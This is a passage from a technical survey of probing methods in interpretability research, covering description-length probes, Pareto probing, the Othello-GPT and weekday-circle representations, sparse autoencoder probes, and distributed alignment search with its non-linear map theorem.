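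Garg compares such gains with the headroom, the gap between what the baseline can predict and what the full input can predict. The full input is a ceiling for any probe because of the data-processing inequality. The headroom had fallen from 0.62 to 0.33 because the new data contained less information about the answer, but the probe recovered about 95% of the headroom both times. This correction needs a good estimate of the ceiling, which Garg could compute for the artificial task but not for most published probes of language models.

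Measuring usable information also doesn't discourage memorising. A family of very large MLPs includes lookup tables with an entry for every word, so information about Hewitt and Liang's random tags would count as usable. The definition limits which functions the probe may use, but adds no penalty for learning any function in the family.

### Charging for what the probe learns: description length

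Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, add the probe's complexity to the score. In the set-up, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe p, sending the label y for an activation x would take −log₂ p(y | x) bits. But Bob does not have the probe, so the message must also include whatever he needs to reproduce it.

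The online code does this without sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting point and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels with a uniform code, which takes log₂K bits per label when there are K classes. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until the last label. The total length is

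L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1,

where the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S, and θᵢ stands for the weights learned from the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and two representations, one from which a probe learns quickly and one from which it learns slowly.

| Labels sent | Quick to learn | Slow to learn |
|---|---|---|
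| First 100 (uniform code) | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| Next 300 | 300 × 0.2 = 60 bits | 300 × 0.9 = 270 bits |
| Last 600 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits | 600 × 0.3 = 180 bits |
| Total | 220 bits | 550 bits |

If both probes reach 0.1 bits per label after training on all 1,000 examples, comparing the finished probes shows no difference, but their description lengths differ by a factor of 2.5. Voita and Titov subtract the finished probe's loss on the whole dataset from the total description length and attribute the rest to the probe itself. Here that loss is 100 bits, which leaves 120 bits for one probe and 450 for the other. Finzi and colleagues use nearly the same quantity, the area under the loss curve above its final value, as a rough measure of how much structure a model has learned from its training data.

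Voita and Titov's second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the weights directly. Its length is KL(β‖α) plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels. The prior α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. Weights take few bits to describe if they stay close to the prior or if their exact values do not matter.

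Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 holds word vectors that don't depend on context. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control | Code length: real tags | Code length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
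| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random control tags than on the real ones, but the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to send. The variational code shows the same pattern, and it also removes units that the probe does not need. On layer 1 it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. Of ten probe designs tested on layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. This is good evidence that description length detects memorising without the careful choice of probe size that Hewitt and Liang needed.

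It is less clear which layer the results favour. The real tags have a shorter code on layer 1 than on layer 2, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more selective on layer 2. The nearest equivalent of selectivity here is the length of the control code minus that of the real code, which is also larger on layer 2 (602, against 419 on layer 1). The two comparisons favour different layers because word identity is harder to extract from layer 2. Comparing the real codes shows how easily the tags can be predicted by any route, while comparing the differences discounts prediction by looking up the word.

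The summary statistic also affects the comparison with untrained networks. In another experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but randomized the weights above them. The online code for part of speech took 462 thousand bits with the word vectors alone, 294 thousand with the random network and 192 thousand with the first layer of the trained one. They usually report compression, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the actual code. Compression rises from 24.5 with the word vectors to 38.5 with the random network and 58.8 with the trained one, so they conclude that random context helps less than half as much as trained context. In bits, however, the random network saves 62% as much as the trained one over the word vectors alone.

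Researchers still use description length on language models. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because accuracy depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the probe. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports compression to compare how models encode the sounds of different languages. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) moves from accuracy to information measures for similar reasons, including accuracy's sensitivity to the probe's capacity and the amount of data.

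*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series model, combines description length with control tasks and proposes that a selective probe should fail to compress the control labels at all. Voita and Titov's probes would not meet that standard, since they compressed the random tags by factors of 7 to 17. They could do this because words recur, and a probe that has memorised a word's tag saves bits each time the word reappears. The standard therefore makes sense only when the control labels have no such repetition.

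### What description length leaves open

The length of the variational code depends on the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, point out that a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour certain probes. In the extreme case, a prior concentrated on weights that already solve the task lets a complicated probe be sent in almost no bits.

In the online code, the learning procedure replaces the prior. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that this code has no explicit complexity penalty, because the sender never transmits the model. A huge probe is not penalized for its size if it learns quickly, and a probe that starts with relevant knowledge has an advantage that the code length does not account for.

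The code length also doesn't show whether the network or the probe did the computation. For the network that stores two bits without combining them, suppose there are 1,000 exclusive-or labels. If an MLP probe learns the rule from the first 100, the other 900 add almost no bits, and the total is about 100 bits. This tenfold compression counts in the network's favor, although the probe computed the exclusive-or. Logistic regression would need about 1,000 bits for the same labels, so the choice of predictor family matters here as much as it does for usable information.

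*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) has the same gap in its argument, which treats a probe's weights as a store of limited size. If the weights hold at most 1,000 bits and there are 100,000 balanced yes-or-no labels, the probe can remember only 0.01 bits per label, so memorising alone allows an accuracy of at most about 56%. The paper's conclusion is that high training accuracy on a large dataset must come from information in the language model's own weights. The limit does rule out memorising as the explanation, but a small probe could still compute the labels from the input, which the activations carry.

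### Plotting accuracy against complexity: Pareto probing

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues prefer to keep accuracy and complexity separate. They train many probes on each representation and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto frontier consists of all such probes. The *Pareto hypervolume* summarises the frontier as the area beneath it, up to a maximum complexity.

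For example, suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and the frontier has two probes, one with complexity 0.1 and accuracy 60%, and the other with complexity 0.5 and accuracy 90%. The best accuracy available is 60% between complexities 0.1 and 0.5, and 90% from 0.5 to 1, so the hypervolume is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69. A representation gets a high hypervolume if simple probes already do well on it.

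For linear probes, the researchers measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe uses, or by its nuclear norm, which also reflects the size of the weights. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels of individual words and measured the probe's accuracy on its training examples. Labels shuffled this way are useless for testing on new examples, but training accuracy on them directly shows how much a probe can memorise.

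On part-of-speech labelling, the simplest probes did best with one-hot codes, ahead of BERT. A very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, which a one-hot code represents directly. A dictionary that gives each word its most common tag is 86% accurate in English. If researchers judged representations only by the simplest probes, they would have to conclude that a list of words encodes more grammar than BERT. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues call that result nonsensical, and it is a strong argument against treating simplicity as a goal in itself.

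One-hot codes have the advantage only with simple probes. Over the whole frontier, BERT has a larger hypervolume than one-hot codes in every language on both easy tasks (labelling parts of speech and naming the relation between two words already known to be linked). However, the gap is often small, and fastText sometimes beats BERT.

The researchers therefore proposed a harder task, full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the grammatical parent of every word in a sentence. The hypervolumes below are for English, with the probe's complexity measured using shuffled labels.

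| Task | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Naming the relation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Full parsing | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.04 on part of speech to 0.17 on parsing. A harder task also leaves more for the probe to compute, but all the representations get the same range of probes, so the probes alone cannot explain the gap. BERT also leads in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. It falls slightly behind fastText in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27), where the training set has only around 3,000 words.

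Plotting both quantities still requires choosing a measure of complexity, and the choice can change which model scores higher. For part of speech in Finnish, fastText scores 0.90 and BERT 0.86 under the nuclear norm, but under rank fastText scores 0.78 and BERT 0.80. With shuffled labels, both score 0.71. The nuclear norm also has no natural maximum, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off, which they set at 400.

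Like Hewitt and Liang's control score, the shuffled-label measure depends on the representation. A probe can memorise different random tags for different occurrences of "dog" with BERT, whose vectors vary with context, but not with fastText, which gives every occurrence the same vector. The same MLP can therefore count as simpler on fastText than on BERT. This favours fastText on part-of-speech labelling, so BERT's small lead in English may be an underestimate.

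## Can a grader be too weak to see what a model represents?

Restricting a probe helps avoid crediting a network with structure it lacks, but it can also hide structure that is there. The best-known example comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs.

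In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, without the rules or the board. The model's top-ranked next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% after. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model could not simply have memorised games.

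Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and MLP probes did very well, so the researchers concluded that the model represents the board in a non-linear form.

### The same board with different labels

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe got almost every square right. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers, in per cent. The two studies used different test games, which may be why their figures for the same kind of probe differ.

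| Study | Network | Labels | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Untrained | Black, white, empty | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Trained | Black, white, empty | 20.4 | 1.7 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Trained | Black, white, empty | 25.0 | 1.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Trained | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4 | not reported |

The linear probe failed on colours for the same reason it fails on exclusive-or. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move, so colour depends on whether two bits match.

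The size of the error fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed at random the colour of the piece on each of the others would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, close to the linear probes' error rate. The linear probes had probably learned which squares were occupied but very little about the colour of the pieces on them.

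Both probes were misleading. Someone with only the linear result would have concluded that the network barely tracks the board. The MLP probe correctly showed that the network represents the board, but the probe itself computed the black-and-white version by combining ownership with whose turn it was. On the untrained network, which served as a control, the MLP probe did hardly better than the linear probe, so it could not work out the whole position from just any activations that reflected the moves.

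Two further findings suggest that the network itself represents squares as "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads, the components that copy information between positions, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also changed how the network represented a square by adding the probe's direction to the activations. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors with this edit and 2.72 without it.

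The probe therefore seemed too weak only because the labels were poorly chosen. Nanda and colleagues give another example, a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation, linearly.

Relabelling also moves some of the computation from the probe to the person who writes the labels. The risk is that a researcher with enough sets of labels to choose from could find one that a linear probe fits by chance. A chance fit is unlikely here, because a single rule covers all 64 squares and the probes were accurate on 1,000 new games.

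### Circles for days and months

Some properties take more than one direction to represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that no rotation of the coordinates can split into parts that are independent or never active together. They grouped similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and the months in another circle.

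Their probe for the circle is linear. If d is the day, numbered from 0 to 6, one weighted sum of the activation predicts cos(2πd/7) and another predicts sin(2πd/7). Together, the two sums give a point on the circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers moved this point to a different day while the model answered questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

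A standard linear probe's result would have depended on its labels. A classifier with one output per day would do perfectly, because a straight line can separate any corner of a heptagon from the others, but its accuracy would not show that the days lie on a circle. A probe that predicts the day's number would do much worse, because the last day and the first are neighbours on the circle but six apart in number. The numbers 0 to 6 have a variance of 4, and the best linear combination of the cosine and the sine accounts for about 2.66 of it, so R² would be 0.66. A researcher might infer that the model represents the day only roughly, when the activation determines it exactly.

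Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a plane in activation space. As with the Othello board, weighted sums can capture them if the labels are chosen suitably.

The circular labels can also mislead. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early" and "very late" shift a day's activation slightly towards the neighbouring day, and took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but stating a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" had a similar effect. The researchers then moved the activation up to halfway towards the next day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02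 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. A circular probe returns an angle for any activation, so it can suggest in-between values that the network doesn't use. The plain seven-way classifier doesn't capture the order of the days, but it avoids this mistake.

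### Encodings that linear probes really do miss

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case that relabelling does not fix. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them in order. A GRU is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and stores all its memory in a single vector, the state.

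The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 entries in the state, stored each symbol's position in the size of its vector. A given symbol's vector always has the same direction, but it is large if the symbol came first and smaller if it came later. The decimal number 372 similarly holds three digits in one quantity at different scales. Its size shows that it is in the three hundreds, but no formula that multiplies a number by a constant and adds another constant will give the last digit of every three-digit number. The digits can instead be read in turn by finding the 3, subtracting 300, and starting again with 72. Similarly, the GRU outputs the symbol with the largest vector, receives that symbol back as input, removes it from the state and moves on to the next.

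Csordás and colleagues tested this account by editing the state so that the network would repeat a different sequence. In the two smallest networks, edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, while edits that scaled a symbol's vector to suit its position worked 83% and 87% of the time. In the largest network, with 1,024 entries, the linear edits always worked.

Networks with 64 entries repeat 97% of sequences perfectly using only their state, so the state must contain the information needed to reproduce those sequences. But a linear probe that had to output the whole sequence at once failed, and its user would have wrongly concluded that the state had lost most of the sequence. An MLP probe also failed, which suggests that more capacity is not enough if it is the wrong kind. Probes that decoded one symbol at a time and used each answer to find the next succeeded,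 and one designed around the scaling scheme was 98% accurate. The state therefore has much more usable information for predictors that work step by step than for those that answer all at once.

Csordás and colleagues found this encoding only in small networks and did not test transformers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a possibly related result. Linear probes that identify the number at each position of a sequence were nearly perfect on plain recurrent networks but less accurate at some positions in GRUs and in LSTMs, which are also gated.

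The evidence for non-linear encoding of grammar is weaker. A structural probe is a linear transformation of the activations, trained so that the distance between two words approximates the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) points out that there is no prior reason to expect BERT to store syntax in a form suited to a linear model. It replaces the linear transformation with a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two activations, which allows curved relationships without the many extra weights of a neural network. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a radial basis function kernel recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Pal and Pawar (2024) used a simpler design in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* and also found that this kernel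 worked better than a linear probe on BERT.

A linear probe would have detected some of the syntax here but underestimated it. But a kernel can do more computation than a linear probe even with the same number of weights, so some of the gain may come from the probe's own computation. The Othello studies checked for this with an untrained network and with a relabelling that removed the need for an MLP. Without such checks, a higher score for the kernel is weaker evidence.

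A stronger probe can also make a negative result more convincing. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looks for spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At one early layer, replacing the linear probe with an MLP probe raised the paper's score for these relations from 0.045 to 0.214, so the linear probe had missed something there. But at every layer, both probes scored below the 0.359 that a linear probe gets from an unordered list of the words. The paper concludes that the late layers have lost the relation. The GRU result calls for some caution here, since an MLP probe can fail to find information that the network later uses.

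### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A probe can be weaker than a linear probe on the full activation, for example by restricting it to a few features from a sparse autoencoder. If those features match the model's own concepts, the restriction should help, especially when there is little training data.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with probes that used the model's raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

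They also tested whether adding sparse probes to the ordinary ones would improve performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they selected a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Sparse probes also gave no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

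A feature can be too narrow. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A researcher who relied on this feature might wrongly conclude that the model does not recognise the same idea in French.

The comparison also depends on how strong the competing probe is. Sparse probes that used only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets. When they could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% against ordinary probes that still used only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that pooling across tokens does not explain every disagreement between studies, because the studies also differ in their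 features, classifiers and baselines.

Later work has not changed the result much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that outperforms older ones on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 tasks. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, while no single sparse feature passed the paper's tests for that property.

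*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the dictionary, the set of directions a sparse autoencoder learns. In artificial data, where the true directions are known, the learned directions were substantially wrong. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that finds the best coefficients for each activation separately did not solve the problem. When given the true dictionary, the same method recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. A sparse probe's failure may therefore show only that the autoencoder learned a poor dictionary.

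### Does the network read its own activations linearly?

The best argument for weak probes is that they resemble the parts of the network that use the activations. In a transformer, each attention head, each neuron and the output layer starts with weighted sums. If a linear probe can extract a property, those components can too. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that these architectural constraints explain why linear methods succeed so often. On this view, a property that only an elaborate probe can extract may be irrelevant to what the network does.

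The Othello and weekday cases support this defence, because both looked like exceptions until someone found the right labels. Kantamneni and colleagues' results are also consistent with it, since logistic regression was most often the best of five types of probe on raw activations, including MLPs. But their MLPs had at most 64 units per layer and trained on no more than 1,024 examples, so the comparison partly reflects which probe learns faster.

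The MLP inside a transformer layer does more than take weighted sums, though. It passes them through a non-linear function and takes weighted sums of the results, as does an MLP probe with one hidden layer. In the exclusive-or example, a later layer of network B could recover the hidden property y with two hidden units. If a probe should match what the network can read, then a linear probe is justified for a single neuron or the output layer, and an MLP probe of similar width is justified for a whole layer.

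*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component whose access to the information is being studied. The small GRUs show why the choice of component matters. Their linear output layer can read the next symbol due because that symbol has the largest vector, but it cannot read later symbols until the network has removed the ones before them. A linear probe therefore correctly shows what the output layer can use at that moment but misses the later symbols the network has stored.

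There is also a mathematical reason why a linear method may fail to read concepts that are stored linearly. Suppose a network stores concepts linearly, so that an activation is the sum of the directions of all the concepts active in a text. If the network has more concepts than dimensions, a weighted sum meant to detect one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a non-linear method needs about 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions to recover them. For linear reading, they use a bound from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), which gives about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the non-linear method but not for the linear one.

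The larger figure applies when linear reading has to work for every combination of active concepts. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) shows that if rare failures are acceptable, the number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to the number of active concepts, not its square. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the difficulty comes from many concepts being active together, not from the total number a network can store. Interference that prevents a linear probe from picking out a concept also prevents any single neuron in the network from doing so, although several neurons together might.

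How often this matters in language models is unclear, but *Steerable but Not Decodable* gives some indication. It studies vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations, and tests whether a decoder can read the answer from the activations. In 61 of 72 combinations of model and task, the model's own output layer could read the answer from an intermediate activation. One more combination needed a simple rescaling first, and another five needed an MLP probe. In the last five, no decoder in the study could read the answer, yet adding the vector still steered the model.

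## Does intervening on the model remove the dependence on capacity?

A probe can show that an activation contains information about a property, but not that the network uses this information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) requires both the information and its use for part of a system to count as representing a property. Researchers test for use by intervening on the network. They change an activation and check whether the output changes as expected, as in the Othello and weekday studies.

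Intervening on the model may not remove the dependence on capacity, because the usual causal test also has a trained component, the alignment map. Interventions seemed to avoid the problem because a probe that has memorised its labels gets a higher score but cannot change the network's answer. The alignment map, however, helps write the altered activation that the network then processes, and can therefore affect its answer.

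### How distributed alignment search works

*Causal abstraction*, the theory behind these tests, treats an algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another. A network implements the algorithm if changing the network's internal state has the same effect on the output as making the matching change to the algorithm's variables.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches a network for a variable of the algorithm. It uses two inputs at a time, a base and a source, and tries to replace the variable's value on the base with its value on the source.

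Network B from the exclusive-or example stores an unrelated bit r and the exclusive-or of y and r. Suppose it then outputs y, and the hypothesis is that y is a variable inside the network. A base with r = 0 and y = 0 has the activation (0,0), and a source with r = 1 and y = 1 has the activation (1,0).

1. Map both activations to new coordinates. A suitable map keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with the exclusive-or of the two. The base becomes (0,0) and the source becomes (1,1).
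2. Swap in the source's value for the coordinate that stands for the variable. Here that is the second coordinate, so the base becomes (0,1).
3. Map the result back to an ordinary activation, which is possible because the map is one-to-one. Here the result is (0,1).
4. Run the rest of the network. Network B takes the exclusive-or of the two coordinates and outputs 1.
5. Compare this with the algorithm's prediction. Setting y to the source's value gives 1, so the two agree.

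*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. With this map, network B agrees with the algorithm on all 16 pairs of activations, so its IIA is 100%. Without any map, swapping the second coordinate works only when the base and the source have the same r, so the IIA is 50%. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that IIA is ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are the same input. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA to measure faithfulness.

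DAS replaced a brute-force search through groups of neurons with gradient descent. It keeps the network frozen and trains the map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The original method allows only orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activation space.

The test can distinguish network B from network A, which no probe on this layer can do. Suppose network A outputs the first of its two bits. The map that worked for B leaves this bit unchanged, so A's output matches the prediction on only 8 of the 16 pairs, no better than chance.

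### Why an unrestricted map can align any network

A different map gives network A a much better score. It numbers A's four activations from 1 to 4 and sends activation i to the point (i, i). Replacing the second coordinate with that of activation j, the source, gives (i, j). If i and j differ, no input leads to this point, so the map can send it back to any unused activation. If A outputs 1 whenever the first coordinate of its activation is above ½, the map can choose an unused activation whose first coordinate is 0.9 when the source's exclusive-or is 1, and 0.1 when it is 0.

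All 12 swaps between different activations now give the correct output. In the other four, the base and the source are the same, so A gives its usual output, which is correct in two of them. The IIA is therefore 14 out of 16, or 88%, even though the network never computes the exclusive-or. The map computes it instead, by supplying the activation that produces each required answer.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned this idea into a general theorem. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some one-to-one map aligns them perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

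- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer is input-injective, meaning that different inputs always give different activations.
- Every layer is output-surjective, meaning that for each possible answer, some activation at that layer would make the network give it. No actual input has to produce that activation.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
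- The network solves the task. Network A does not, which is why it missed two of the 16 pairs.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Because there are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, the map can give each activation a different value in every new coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, which determines the value of every variable in the algorithm. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs. If the combination is new, the map sends it back to an unused activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. Output-surjectivity guarantees enough of these activations. At least one coordinate in each layer is never swapped and carries the values of the earlier variables to later layers.

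The assumptions are fairly mild. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports injectivity for decoder-only language models, and Sutter and colleagues prove a version for transformers with random weights. Surjectivity can fail if the output layer is too narrow for some tokens ever to be the top prediction, but this seems rare in practice. The theorem doesn't establish whether training would find such a map from a limited number of examples.

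### What flexible maps find in practice

Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map. The simplest kept the original coordinates and only chose which neurons to swap. The linear map was an orthogonal matrix, as in the original DAS. The non-linear map was a RevNet, a neural network whose layers can be run exactly in reverse. The researchers could make it more flexible by adding or widening layers.

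The main task was hierarchical equality, in which a small MLP receives four vectors and must decide whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. Suppose the left pair of the base input matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "false". Replacing the result of the left equality with the result from a source input whose left pair differs should change the answer to "true".

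IIA for this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, so a researcher might have concluded that the variables are available only in the earlier layers. But IIA was close to perfect in every layer with the RevNet. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% IIA on MLPs with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

The language-model experiments used *indirect object identification*. A sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task, but non-linear maps could align all four with the algorithm. The maps also reached 100% IIA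 on models of every size when the weights were random. The two smallest models aligned less well after training than before.

As the largest model trained, simpler maps became able to reach high IIA. The most flexible map, an eight-layer RevNet, gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, starting from random weights, even though the model began to master the task only around step 3,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

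The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for an equality between two vectors. This is equivalent to "b and (a or c)", so the two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. At the second layer, a linear map gave perfect IIA for the algorithm each network was trained to use. IIA for the other algorithm was about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. With the RevNet, a more flexible map, these differences almost disappeared, so IIA no longer showed which algorithm a network used.

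Flexible maps also have limits. One proposed algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first vector, x₁, into a variable. The theorem applies to this algorithm, but IIA stayed around 50% even with the RevNet. With 1,000 training examples, the RevNet reached over 99% on those same examples, but with 1.28 million it did not get above 55%. Sutter and colleagues conclude that it lacked the capacity for such a complicated function. The result also depends on how long the map is trained. On the smallest Pythia model with random weights, the map's loss stopped improving for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so a researcher who had stopped early would have reported that no alignment exists.

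### Do new inputs expose a false alignment?

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, so an obvious remedy is to test maps on new inputs. In the main language-model experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When the researchers tested on new names, they could no longer align the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. They could still align the trained model, perfectly with a RevNet as the map and fairly well with a linear map.

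The map had probably learned something specific to each name, as probes do with words in a control task. Separating the names prevented this and made the comparison with random weights informative again.

On hierarchical equality, however, the maps reached over 80% on untrained MLPs even when tested on new inputs. The task's vectors are random numbers, so practically all the test vectors were new. The RevNets whose scores did not distinguish the two logical algorithms were also tested on new examples. As with probes, held-out tests can rule out a map that memorises, but not one that learns to do the computation itself.

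### Can a limit on the map solve the problem?

The theorem has a precedent in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, the claim that a system implements a computation becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, much as usable information is defined relative to a family of predictors.

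Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes the left-hand equality and the final answer, but never the right-hand equality. The final answer is whether the two equalities agree, so a one-to-one map can recover the right-hand equality from the other two values. Under that map, the circuit implements the algorithm that computes both equalities separately. They ask whether anyone would want to say this, and argue that such questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

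Anyone who gives this reply accepts the theorem and gives up the idea of unqualified implementation. Linear maps are the natural class to choose. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had turned out to be stored non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps picked out the right algorithm in the networks where it was known. But they say they cannot turn the intuition in favour of linear maps into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy. A linear limit can also miss real structure, as in the small recurrent networks that store sequences by scale.

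### Linear maps can create an effect too

Makelov and colleagues had already described a way for linear interventions to mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Suppose an activation has two coordinates, c and d. Coordinate c is −1 or +1 depending on the input, but later layers ignore it. Coordinate d controls the output but is 0 for every input. Neither coordinate carries information from the input to the output.

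Suppose the base is at (−1, 0) and the source is at (1, 0), and we swap only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (0, 1). This changes d from 0 to 1, which changes the output. If the base and the source trade places, the output changes in the opposite direction. The swap uses information from a disconnected direction to activate a dormant one, so the diagonal wrongly appears to store a variable that the network uses.

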